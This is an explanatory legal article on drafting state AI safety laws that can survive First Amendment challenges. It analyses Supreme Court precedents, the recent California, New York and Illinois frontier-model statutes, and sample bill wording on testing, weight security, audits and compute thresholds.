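# Drafting AI safety laws that can survive a First Amendment challenge

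## How a free-speech challenge to an AI law works

The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. Its text mentions only Congress, but through the Fourteenth Amendment it also binds the states. When a legislature regulates artificial intelligence, a company or trade association can sue, arguing that the law restricts speech or orders someone to speak (compelled speech). Plaintiffs often sue before anyone has enforced the law. They claim that the law is invalid in general (a facial challenge) and ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks enforcement while the case is pending. The judge then has to predict who will win, and the prediction depends heavily on which constitutional test the judge applies.

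A Texas statute shows how much the outcome can depend on which test a court applies. In 2023 Texas required commercial websites to verify that visitors were adults if more than a third of a site's material was sexual and harmful to minors. A federal trial court applied the hardest test and blocked the law. The appeals court applied the easiest one and lifted the block. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court decided that both courts had used the wrong test, applied one in between, and upheld the law.

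AI safety laws raise the same problem in a less familiar setting. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, uses its weights, the huge set of numbers adjusted during training, to generate text in reply to a user's request. A legislature worried about catastrophic risk, meaning mass death or very large damage, might require developers to test their models or secure the weights, or prohibit models from explaining how to make a biological weapon. A good lawyer can describe almost any of these requirements as a rule about speech.

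### What a court asks, and in what order

A court first asks whether the law regulates speech or conduct. Ordinary regulation of conduct, such as a rule about brake pads, needs only a rational basis, meaning the state wins if anyone can conceive of a reasonable ground for it. But courts treat conduct as expression when the person intends to convey a particular message and onlookers are likely to understand it, as with burning a flag at a protest.

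If the law applies to speech, the court checks whether the speech falls into one of the historic categories that the First Amendment doesn't protect. The U.S. Supreme Court gives obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement and speech integral to criminal conduct as examples. States can generally ban these outright, again if they have a rational basis.

A content-based law applies to protected speech because of its subject or message. A content-neutral law may burden protected speech, but its reach and purpose do not depend on what anyone says. For example, a ban on amplified sound after 10 p.m. is content-neutral, but a ban on amplified sermons is content-based. A law with neutral wording still counts as content-based if the state cannot justify it without referring to the speech's content. By this test, a duty to guard model weights against theft looks content-neutral, while a ban on outputs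 about nerve agents looks content-based.

The sorting then fixes the level of scrutiny, which is to say how much the state has to prove.

| Level | Where it applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Content-based laws on protected speech | A compelling interest, and the least restrictive means of serving it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Content-neutral laws, and laws that burden speech only incidentally | An important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and no burden on substantially more speech than necessary |
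| Rational-basis review | Conduct and unprotected speech | Any reasonably conceivable ground |

Advertising and the factual disclosures that governments demand of businesses go through gentler tests of their own, the Central Hudson test and Zauderer review.

A law subject to strict scrutiny almost always fails. By the U.S. Supreme Court's own count, it has held only once in a First Amendment case that a law triggered strict scrutiny and passed. That case, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), upheld a federal ban on knowingly giving material support to foreign terrorist organizations. The precedent is relevant to AI safety laws because helping a terrorist group is close to the harm they aim to prevent. However, the Court reached its result by deferring to the executive branch's view of the facts in national security and foreign affairs, and it has since called the case unusual. Congress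 might be able to claim the same deference for an AI safety law, but a state legislature has no obvious claim to it.

### Incidental burdens: O'Brien and the Texas case

Many laws aimed at conduct also restrict speech incidentally. The leading case on such laws is *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War and was convicted under a federal law against destroying draft cards. The Court upheld his conviction and set out four conditions for laws that restrict speech incidentally. The government must have the power to regulate the matter; the law must further an important or substantial interest; that interest must be unrelated to suppressing expression; and the law must restrict speech no more than the interest requires. Draft cards served as proof of registration, so the government had a reason to preserve them whatever the burner meant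 to say. Later cases hold that the last condition does not require the government to choose the least restrictive means available.

Drafters of AI safety laws want their laws judged under O'Brien, and the Texas case made that slightly easier. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that states may keep minors away from material that is obscene for minors, and that this power includes ordinary means of enforcement, such as the proof of age required to buy alcohol. It concluded that nobody, adult or child, has a right to see such material without showing proof of age. Adults do have a right to the material itself, but the Court treated the burden of the age check as incidental and compared it directly to the burden in O'Brien's draft-card case. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the Texas law, because protecting children was an important interest and websites already used the verification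 methods the statute allowed.

Three justices dissented in an opinion by Justice Elena Kagan, who thought the statute was plainly content-based. The majority agreed that the law picked out speech by its content, but said that speech was unprotected as far as the age check went. The case's usefulness for AI is doubtful because material obscene for minors is protected for adults but not for minors, a split status that few if any other kinds of speech share. A law that made developers check customers' identities before giving them access to a model's advanced knowledge of pathogens would resemble the Texas statute in form. But the state would still have to persuade a court that the restricted material was unprotected, and much of it would be ordinary virology.

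A second lesson is easier to carry over. In 2004 the Court had left in place an injunction against a federal law of 1998 on the same subject, and the Texas majority distinguished that law partly by its drafting. The 1998 act made it a crime to post the material for commercial purposes, with age verification as a defense. A website that had checked every visitor could still face charges and would have to prove its innocence at trial. Under the Texas statute the state must prove that the site failed to check. An AI bill can follow either pattern. The risky one prohibits the release of a dangerous model and adds:

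> It is a defense that the developer completed the tests in subsection (b).

The safer one builds compliance into the violation:

> A developer violates this section only if it releases a covered model without first completing the tests in subsection (b).

### Code, weights and outputs

All of this depends on whether AI code, weights and outputs count as speech, which courts have not settled.

Code has the longest history in court. In the 1990s the government treated encryption software as a munition and required a license to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued because he wanted to publish an encryption program. A federal trial court held that his source code (the form that programmers write and read) was speech, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with him. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion to rehear the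 case, the government loosened its rules, and no final appellate decision followed. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, stress that *Bernstein* therefore binds no court, and that it did not extend to object code, the version that instructs a machine. Two other appeals courts did leave precedents. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) the Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech, but it applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

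Code is sometimes speech, but the government may still regulate its function. Model weights seem less likely to count as speech, because no person writes them and hardly anyone can read them. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a developer's algorithms but not the weights.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is a widely cited ruling on whether the First Amendment protects AI output. A mother sued the company behind Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her teenage son died by suicide following long exchanges with one of them. The company asked the federal court in Orlando to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects chatbot output. The court refused on May 21, 2025. It accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court had once let a beer vendor assert her customers'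 rights. But it was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The company had compared its chatbots to video-game characters and to people on social media without explaining why they were alike, and the court doubted that a language model's words reflected any human being's expressive choice. The product-liability claims could proceed to the extent that they rested on defects in the app's design, such as missing age checks, rather than on the ideas the chatbot expressed.

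The ruling in *Garcia* is narrower than its reputation suggests. A trial judge declined to rule for the company at an early stage, but she did not hold that chatbot output is unprotected. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free-speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), calls her analysis cursory and notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a refusal right away. The parties later settled. A better-argued motion might fare differently, even before the same judge.

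Rulings since then have mostly involved social media, and they favor the states. On June 9, 2026, a California judge let stand a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a minor. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, a lawyer's commentary, the judge separated liability for design features from liability for content. On August 5, 2026, a federal judge in California declined to block a state law that keeps addictive feeds from minors without parental consent. According to Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*, he reasoned that the feeds are not the platforms' speech because they mirror users' own interests. Both rulings help a state that wants to present a safety rule as a design rule. But the analogy is weaker for chatbots, because a feed arranges posts that people wrote, while a chatbot composes the words itself, which makes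 its design much harder to separate from its content.

The question is still being litigated. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports on a federal case in which a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University attack that killed her husband.

### Three views of model output

Salib, a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, takes the view most favorable to regulation in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. Salib argues by elimination. An AI system has no constitutional rights, so its output cannot be its own protected speech. The output is not the developer's speech, because the developer did not write the weights, cannot predict the answers and would disagree with many of them. Nor is it the user's, since people ask a chatbot questions to hear something they had not thought of. Corporations have speech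 rights only through the humans behind them. Salib concludes that users get a weaker form of protection, based on their interest in listening to AI and in using it to produce their own speech.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* starts from much the same facts but emphasizes that models are tools. They help people compose and refine expression, and they also do things that express nothing, like designing proteins. The essay argues that laws burdening such tools should face intermediate scrutiny. It defended California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have made developers of the largest models either certify that a model lacked extreme hazardous capabilities or take precautions against their use. It concedes that a law forbidding AI to criticize the government would fail a First Amendment challenge, and that a safety law that deliberately set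 impossible standards might too. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, so no court tested the argument.

Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, written for the think tank TechFreedom, disagrees with both. His best argument rests on the reader's rights rather than the speaker's. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court relied on the reader's right to receive information when it struck down a law that made Americans send in a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. If people may read a foreign government's pamphlets, Barthold argues, they may read a chatbot's answers. He also argues that developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and set guardrails, relying on *Moody v. NetChoice*, the 2024 decision on how social media companies moderate posts. FIRE's *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem* makes the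 same point about fine-tuning and filters. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* is less absolute, and allows that a model acting as an agent in the world may not get the same treatment as one supplying information.

The three camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Salib and the Lawfare scholars both grant that users have some First Amendment interest in what a model produces, so the dispute is over how strong that interest is. *Lamont* is a problem for the deferential side because the Court protected listeners against a rather small burden, having to return a postcard to receive certain mail. The editorial-control argument is harder to apply to outputs that no one at the company foresaw or wanted, most clearly instructions for a weapon. Neither side can point to an appellate ruling on a language model that settles the dispute.

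### Drafting for the least favorable judge

A legislature cannot wait for that ruling or choose the judge who will hear a challenge, so it is prudent to write the law as if the most speech-protective view were correct. The main duties should cover things a developer must do whatever its model says, so that strict scrutiny does not apply. If the bill must limit outputs directly, the limit should stay close to unprotected speech, such as help that is integral to a crime, and the state should be ready to prove that nothing less restrictive would work. If a court later adopts Salib's view, the law will easily survive the challenge.

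Salib himself warns that laws narrowed to survive the strictest tests "will deliver far less safety" than laws that put effectiveness first. He believes that effective rules must restrict dangerous outputs broadly and early. If he is right, careful drafting gives up real protection. But a court applying the strictest test would probably block a broad output rule with an injunction, and the rule would protect no one while it was blocked.

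## Regulating what developers do instead of what models say

Suppose a state senator wants to stop AI models from helping anyone build a weapon that could kill thousands of people. Her sample bill begins as one sentence:

> A developer may not release an AI model that outputs instructions for making a weapon capable of causing mass casualties.

A law that bans models from giving certain answers is very hard to defend in court, though many people would write the rule this way. A judge would have to look at the subject of the model's answers to decide whether the developer broke the law. The law would be content-based because it would outlaw a page on making nerve gas and allow a page on making soap.

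The state's lawyers would probably reply that weapon instructions are speech integral to crime, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. That may be true of some answers, but the sentence covers far more, including answers given when nobody planned a crime. The person asking might be a toxicologist or a novelist, and the answer might repeat what any university library holds.

Calling the ban a rule about conduct wouldn't help much either. The federal government tried that in *Holder*, where the plaintiffs wanted to teach terrorist groups to settle disputes peacefully under international law. The Supreme Court upheld the law against supporting such groups but applied strict scrutiny, because whether the plaintiffs broke it depended on what they said.

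*Kohls v. Bonta* shows how a law aimed at AI-made content can fail in court. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign video in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her own candidacy. California then passed a law against distributing materially deceptive election content, and Kohls sued. A federal judge in Sacramento blocked most of the law in October 2024. He found it content-based and much broader than defamation law, and he thought the state could rely on less restrictive remedies, such as letting people answer false speech with true speech. The law allowed labeled parody, but the required label would have filled the screen in Kohls's video. In August 2025 the judge held that the law violated the First Amendment.

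California would have a stronger case for the senator's bill than it had against Kohls, because political parody is closer to the core of what the First Amendment protects than recipes for nerve gas are. But the bill, like the law Kohls challenged, makes liability depend on what the content conveys, so the state would have to meet the same demanding test.

### The same bill as duties on the developer

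The senator can pursue the same goal by regulating the company's work. Her second draft reads:

> A developer shall (a) maintain reasonable safeguards against theft of a covered model's weights; (b) before releasing a covered model, test whether it materially increases anyone's ability to cause catastrophic harm; (c) write a safety framework and follow it; (d) report critical safety incidents to the state; and (e) hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with this section.

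Three states have enacted laws built on similar duties. California passed the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) in 2025. New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The newest is Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026.

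The best precedent for this approach is *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), which involved an adult bookstore near Buffalo, New York. An undercover deputy sheriff saw customers having sex on the premises and people soliciting for prostitution. New York law allowed officials to close any building used for prostitution for a year. The owner objected that the closure would stop the store from selling books. The Supreme Court ruled, 6 to 3, that the closure raised no First Amendment issue. It didn't even apply the O'Brien test for expressive conduct, because the prostitution expressed nothing. The Court pointed out that almost any penalty burdens speech in some way. Imprisoning a thief, for example, keeps him from giving speeches in the park.

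*Arcara* strongly supports the sample bill's security duty. An inspector could find that a company had left its weights on an unprotected server without having to read any of the model's output, and the duty would be the same whatever the model wrote. If the company had to delay a release to fix its security, users would lose access to some speech for a while, as the bookstore's customers did.

However, the Court in *Arcara* said it would look more closely when expressive conduct drew the penalty in the first place, or when a rule about nonexpressive activity inevitably singled out people engaged in expression. Its example of the latter was a Minnesota tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used. A trade association would compare AI developers to those newspapers and argue that a law covering only them singles out expression in the same way. The state could answer that its law selects companies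 by how much computation they use and how much damage their products could do, but the law's coverage rules would have to match that claim.

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) left this question open. Congress had ordered TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or see it shut down in the United States. The Court acknowledged that it had never set out a clear framework for rules that regulate nonexpressive activity but fall mostly on speakers. It assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and upheld the law because Congress's worry about China collecting Americans' data was unrelated to what anyone posted. So a drafter should expect to defend even a security rule under intermediate scrutiny. A state could probably do that, since preventing the theft of dangerous technology is an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas.

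A safety law that passes the federal test may still fail under a state constitution. When *Arcara* went back to New York, the state's highest court held that the closure violated the free-speech guarantee in the state constitution because officials had not shown that they needed so broad a remedy.

### Information as speech: Sorrell and model weights

*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) is the main case for a developer arguing that a rule about model weights regulates speech. Pharmacies sell records of which drugs each doctor prescribes, and drug companies use them to decide which doctors to visit and what to say. Vermont barred the use of these records for marketing unless the doctor agreed, but allowed other uses, such as research. The state argued that it was regulating a commodity, but the Supreme Court disagreed, 6 to 3. It reasoned that creating and sharing information is speech, and that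 Vermont had singled out particular content and particular speakers for worse treatment. The law failed even under the intermediate test for commercial speech.

Weights are information too, at least in the sense that they are numbers in a file. A developer that wants to publish them could argue that a ban on publication is a ban on sharing information. The Lawfare essay answers that a state may restrict weights for what they do, since they express nothing. That is a good argument, but no appellate court has accepted it for weights, and a drafter doesn't need to bet the security duty on it. The duty can forbid carelessness with the weights and leave publication alone:

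> This subsection does not limit a developer's choice to publish the weights of its own model.

New York and Illinois do something similar by limiting their security requirements to unreleased weights. Large developers must describe and follow practices for securing those weights from unauthorized transfer, and a company that publishes its weights on purpose has made no unauthorized transfer.

The extra sentence has a serious drawback, because once a company has published its weights, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and the state cannot get them back. A legislature that thinks open release is the main danger will want to restrict it, and should then take a second lesson from *Sorrell* and treat all publishers alike. A law that let universities post the weights of a dangerous model but barred companies from posting the same file would closely resemble the Vermont law the Court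 struck down in that case.

### Calling speech conduct: Chiles v. Salazar

The strongest recent warning against relabeling speech as conduct is the Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who uses only talk therapy, brought an as-applied challenge, contesting the law only as it applied to that therapy. Two lower courts treated the law as regulating professional conduct and upheld it under rational-basis review. On March 31, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed by a vote of 8 to 1 and told the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny. SCOTUSblog read the opinion as a strong hint that the ban would fail.

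Colorado had argued that its law mostly restricted treatments, including electric shocks, and so affected speech only incidentally. Justice Neil Gorsuch answered that the general thrust of a law doesn't settle the matter. A court has to look at the application in front of it, and all Chiles did was speak. He allowed that a burden on speech can be incidental in two situations:

- The law restricts speech because it is closely tied to some separate illegal act. An offer to sell contraband is an example.
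- The law restricts conduct for reasons unrelated to any message. A ban on outdoor fires also stops a protester from burning a flag.

Chiles's counseling fit neither description. Her clients could lawfully try to change their own behavior, and Colorado objected to what she said to them.

The senator's first draft has the same weakness, and she couldn't cure it by renaming the violation:

> Releasing a model that provides weapon instructions is an unsafe engineering practice.

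This version sounds like a product rule, but the model's text is still what makes the practice unsafe. The Supreme Court has also rejected another argument a state might try. Colorado combined the history of medical licensing, informed consent and malpractice suits to argue that states may regulate "substandard care" even when the care consists of words. The Court refused to build a new category of less-protected speech out of separate traditions. A state that asked for such a category for unsafe AI output would have even less history to cite.

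*Chiles* also helps drafters. The recent 8-to-1 decision includes the outdoor-fire example, and a duty to secure model weights is much more like a fire ban than a ban on counseling. The opinion distinguished malpractice suits too, partly because the patient must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury, which leaves room for lawful speech. This suggests that a penalty for carelessness that caused actual harm is easier to defend than a penalty for a model's words alone.

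Justice Elena Kagan's concurrence, which Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined, gives states some hope of defending even a law on outputs. Colorado's law took a side, because it let a counselor affirm a client's identity but not help the client change it. Kagan wrote that a law that restricts speech by subject matter without taking a side raises a harder question, and that the Court has often relaxed its scrutiny when there is no realistic possibility that officials are suppressing ideas. A ban on weapon recipes takes no side. But Kagan was writing about doctors and counselors, she spoke for two justices, and the majority kept strict scrutiny as the general rule. The concurrence is useful in a brief defending such a law, but it is not a reliable guide to wording one.

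Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that the ruling will reach well beyond conversion therapy. Its focus on how a law applies in each case may cause the most trouble for AI laws. A company whose chatbot only answers questions in text, and cannot run programs or operate equipment, could concede that a safety law is valid for models that carry out cyberattacks and still argue that, as applied to its chatbot, the law regulates only speech. This argument is weaker the more a duty concerns things every developer does, such as running servers and controlling who has access.

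### Is testing just a ban by another route?

The best objection to the second draft is that testing could have the same effect as the senator's first draft. Evaluators find out whether a model can help build a biological weapon largely by asking it questions and grading the answers, so they have to decide which information is dangerous. If a bad grade leads to penalties, the company will train the model to stop giving those answers.

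The statutes give this objection some support. Under the New York and Illinois laws, catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model will provide "expert-level assistance" in creating a biological weapon, and assistance from a chatbot consists of words. Both laws exclude information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form. The exclusion narrows the laws and helps defend them, but applying it requires comparing what the model wrote with what is already public.

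The state can argue that tests measure what a model can do, and that much of this isn't speech, such as breaking into a computer network or getting around its developer's controls. Even for weapons, an evaluator can measure what people manage to do by giving volunteers laboratory tasks and comparing those who have the model's help with those who don't. But the model helps them by telling them things, and *Sorrell* weakens the state's argument there, because the Court refused to let a state burden truthful information out of fear that people would use it badly. That case was about sales pitches to doctors, though, and a court might well rule differently on information that helps people make a pathogen.

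The state can also argue that a law isn't content-based just because someone must read the speech to apply it. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that separate rules for billboards advertising something located elsewhere were not content-based, even though an inspector had to read a billboard to know which rules applied. But those rules depended only on the location of what was advertised. An evaluator who reads an answer to see whether it explains how to culture anthrax is checking its subject matter, so the case gives only partial support.

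The Lawfare essay addresses this objection by imagining a rule that requires experts to try to get a model to design a new biological weapon. If they succeed and the company can't prevent it, the company must keep the model off the market. The essay compares this to a ban on burning during a dry summer, which stops protesters from burning effigies but doesn't violate their rights. The comparison works well for a model that produces a working design, which is closer to a tool than to an argument. It works less well for a model that explains published methods clearly, because a burn ban applies whatever the effigy represents, while a rule against such explanations would depend on their content.

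The reply that carries most weight depends on drafting. A test is a proxy for a content ban only if a bad result triggers a ban. The senator can cut that link:

> A developer shall choose and record its own test methods. A test result does not by itself prohibit the release of a model.

This wording requires the company to find out what its product can do. Car makers and drug companies have similar duties, and the company can comply without changing any of its model's answers. But a company could learn that its model is dangerous and release it anyway, and the state would have to rely on the company's own framework, on publicity or on later liability to stop it.

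### The duties from safest to most exposed

The table ranks the sample bill's duties and three that the senator might add. The grades are predictions based on cases about bookstores, pharmacies and counselors, so a court could disagree with any of them.

| Duty | Best argument against it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the weights | The law singles out companies whose products generate speech | Low |
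| Be able to shut the model down | A forced shutdown would cut users off from speech | Low, if the duty only covers having the ability |
| Write a framework and follow it | The state makes the company take positions on disputed risks | Low to moderate |
| Report incidents | Compelled speech | Moderate |
| Submit to audits | The auditor applies the state's view of acceptable speech | Moderate; depends on what the auditor checks |
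| Test for dangerous capabilities | Proxy for a content ban | Moderate |
| Withhold a model that poses unreasonable risk | Content ban, and possibly a prior restraint | High |
| Make the model refuse certain requests | Openly dictates content | Highest |

The framework duty can turn into a content rule without anyone noticing. Suppose a company's framework says its model will refuse questions about nerve agents, and the model later answers one. If the state fines the company for breaking its framework, it is penalizing an answer. The state's best precedent for such a fine is *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), in which two newspapers printed a source's name after promising to keep it secret. The Supreme Court let the source sue because the law on broken promises applies to everyone and the newspapers had chosen the restriction themselves. A developer would reply that it chose nothing, since the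 statute made it write a framework. That reply is weak as long as the company decides what goes in the framework, but it would become strong if officials started rejecting frameworks that let a model discuss certain subjects.

A refusal duty has no such cover. It would read something like this:

> (f) A developer shall ensure that a covered model refuses requests for instructions for making a mass-casualty weapon.

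This rule restates the first draft as a duty. If a legislature decides it needs the rule, perhaps because it agrees with Salib that safety requires limits on outputs, it can improve the rule's odds in court by tying it closely to crime, as *Chiles* allows. The rule could apply only when the user has revealed a plan to hurt people and exclude information that is already public. It should also be in its own section so that a court can strike it down without affecting the security duty.

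### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

California's vetoed bill and the three later statutes fall at different places on this scale. The version of the vetoed bill that the California Legislature passed, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), dropped the certification option in the draft that Lawfare defended and imposed a general duty of reasonable care.

Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against unauthorized access, including by "advanced persistent threats" (skilled, well-funded attackers such as foreign intelligence services). It would have had to be able to promptly shut down the model and any copies it controlled. It would also have had to write a safety and security protocol that included a testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown, and that was specific enough for an outsider to check compliance. Senior staff would have been responsible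 for carrying out the protocol as written. The developer would also have had a general duty to take reasonable care to keep models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm, which covered mass casualties from weapons, cyberattacks that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage, and comparable disasters. It could not have released a model that posed such a risk.

The later laws keep much of this structure but let the company set the standard. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes SB 53's framework as an explanation of how the company identifies, assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks. The lists of topics in the New York and Illinois laws are nearly identical, and according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a common state model is emerging.

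| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Reasonable protections, set by statute | Company's own practices | Company's own practices | Company's own practices |
| Shutdown ability | Required | No | No | No |
| Risk testing | Protocol must include a procedure that takes reasonable care | Company describes its own approach | Company describes its own approach and thresholds | Company describes its own approach and thresholds |
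| State limit on release for risk | Yes, for unreasonable risk | No | No | No |
| Written plan | Must meet a reasonable-care standard | Must publish and follow | Must publish and follow | Must publish and follow, from 2028 |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annual independent audit | Yes, from 2026 | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

In New York and Illinois, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

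The three later laws dropped SB 1047's release ban, which is the most important change for defending them against a free-speech challenge. SB 1047 would have let a state official argue in court that a model was too dangerous to publish, sometimes because of what it told people. Its definition of critical harm covered cyberattacks that a model conducted, but it also covered speech, because it included attacks for which a model gave "precise instructions". A company that sued over the bill would have focused on the speech rather than the conduct, and *Chiles* would have helped it. Under the later laws, no official has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

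One provision in the newer laws still looks a little like a license. New York and Illinois bar a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its fee. A challenger could call this a prior restraint. The claim seems weak, because the filing mostly covers names, addresses, owners and contact people, and neither law gives officials a power to refuse a filing because they dislike the model. A drafter copying the provision should say so expressly:

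> The agency shall accept any complete filing.

### Auditing under SB 315

Illinois was the first state to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

The Illinois General Assembly focused mostly on keeping the auditor independent and informed. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The company must show the auditor unredacted documents, but may require them to be read on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor's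 report must state whether the company substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

What the auditor checks matters more for the First Amendment than who the auditor is. Under SB 315 the question is whether the company wrote the framework, followed it and published what the law requires. The auditor doesn't have to decide which answers a model should give. SB 1047's auditor would have had to check compliance with the reasonable-care duty as well, and so would have had to form a view on how much risk from a model's answers was too much. The senator can follow Illinois:

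> The auditor shall report whether the developer complied with subsections (a) through (d). The auditor is not required to judge whether any output of a model is acceptable.

An audit is much easier to defend when the auditor compares the company's actions with the company's own plan. But a company with a weak plan can pass such an audit every year by following the plan.

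## Deciding which developers and models are covered

The senator's second draft puts duties on "a developer" of "a covered model" without defining either term, so it could apply to a graduate student who trains a small model on a laptop. Both terms need definitions, and a judge will read them closely because *Arcara* allows First Amendment challenges to laws that single out speakers.

### What a compute threshold counts

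Training a model adjusts its weights over and over, which takes a great many additions and multiplications. A law with a compute threshold applies to models trained with more than a set number of these operations. California, New York and Illinois all set the number at 10^26, which is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performed a quadrillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach it. A developer could get there in less than two weeks with a hundred thousand such chips running at full speed, but no one would use that much computing power by accident.

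This kind of trigger is attractive in a speech case because it does not depend on the content of a model's output. A model trained with 10^26 operations counts the same whether it writes sermons or criticism of the governor. An inspector could apply the trigger using the records of the training run and, as with the duty to secure weights, would not have to read the model's output.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text of SB 53. The law defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes the developer makes. A company therefore can't stay exempt by stopping just short of the threshold and adding more training later. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started training one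 and intends to use that much computation. Someone who downloads a finished frontier model and adapts it with little computation is probably not covered, because that person never used or planned to use 10^26 operations. This exempts hobbyists and researchers, but also people who strip the safeguards from a published model.

The laws add a revenue test. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only these companies have to write and follow a safety framework. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents. The civil-penalty sections in the New York State Senate and Illinois General Assembly texts name only large frontier developers, so smaller ones can't be fined under those sections.

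New York adopted this definition through amendments. The legislature first passed a version covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of at least $100 million, much as SB 1047 would have done. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill put broad obligations on developers "without adequate specificity", and on March 27, 2026 she signed amendments that followed California, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

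### When singling out a few speakers is suspect

A law can set a neutral numerical threshold and still treat developers unequally. The main precedent against narrow coverage is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the ink-and-paper tax case that *Arcara* cited. Minnesota exempted newspapers from its sales tax but taxed the paper and ink they used. It later exempted the first $100,000 of these supplies each year, so most papers owed nothing. In 1974 only 11 publishers owed the tax, and the Star Tribune paid about two-thirds of the total.

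The Court struck down the tax even though it found no sign that Minnesota wanted to punish anyone for what they printed. It reasoned that a legislature would face broad opposition if it overtaxed every business, but could threaten a few newspapers with ruin at little political risk. The exemption made this worse by concentrating the tax on a handful of papers. Minnesota argued that the ink tax cost newspapers less than the ordinary sales tax would have, but the Court rejected this defense because judges could easily get such comparisons wrong. A state that defends its AI law by saying the duties are light should expect the same answer.

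An older case described in the same opinion shows how a size threshold can hide an intent to target critics, even when it uses a measure as neutral as computation. In the 1930s Louisiana taxed the advertising revenue of newspapers with a weekly circulation above 20,000. The tax applied to 13 of at least 124 publishers. All but one of the papers it covered had opposed Senator Huey Long, and Long and the governor called it a tax on lying in a circular to legislators. The Court struck it down in *Grosjean v. American Press Co.* (1936).

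Exemptions can cause the same trouble. Arkansas charged sales tax on general-interest magazines but not on newspapers or on religious, professional, trade and sports journals, according to the Free Speech Center's *Arkansas Writers' Project, Inc. v. Ragland*, an encyclopedia entry. A tax official had to look at what a magazine was about to know whether it owed tax. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arkansas Writers' Project, Inc. v. Ragland*, decided in 1987, the justices held that a wish to encourage communication could not justify taxing only some publishers. An AI bill would repeat the mistake with a clause like this:

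> This act does not apply to models designed for news, education or religious instruction.

By contrast, in *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), usually called *Turner I*, the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a law that favored some speakers over others. Congress had required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations. The Court held that a law that distinguishes between speakers gets strict scrutiny when the distinction reflects a preference for what the favored speakers say, but it found that Congress had distinguished these speakers by how they delivered their programs. The Court also held that *Minneapolis Star* didn't control the case, because the rules covered nearly every cable system in the country and because cable had a special characteristic that justified different treatment, the operator's control of the wire into the home.

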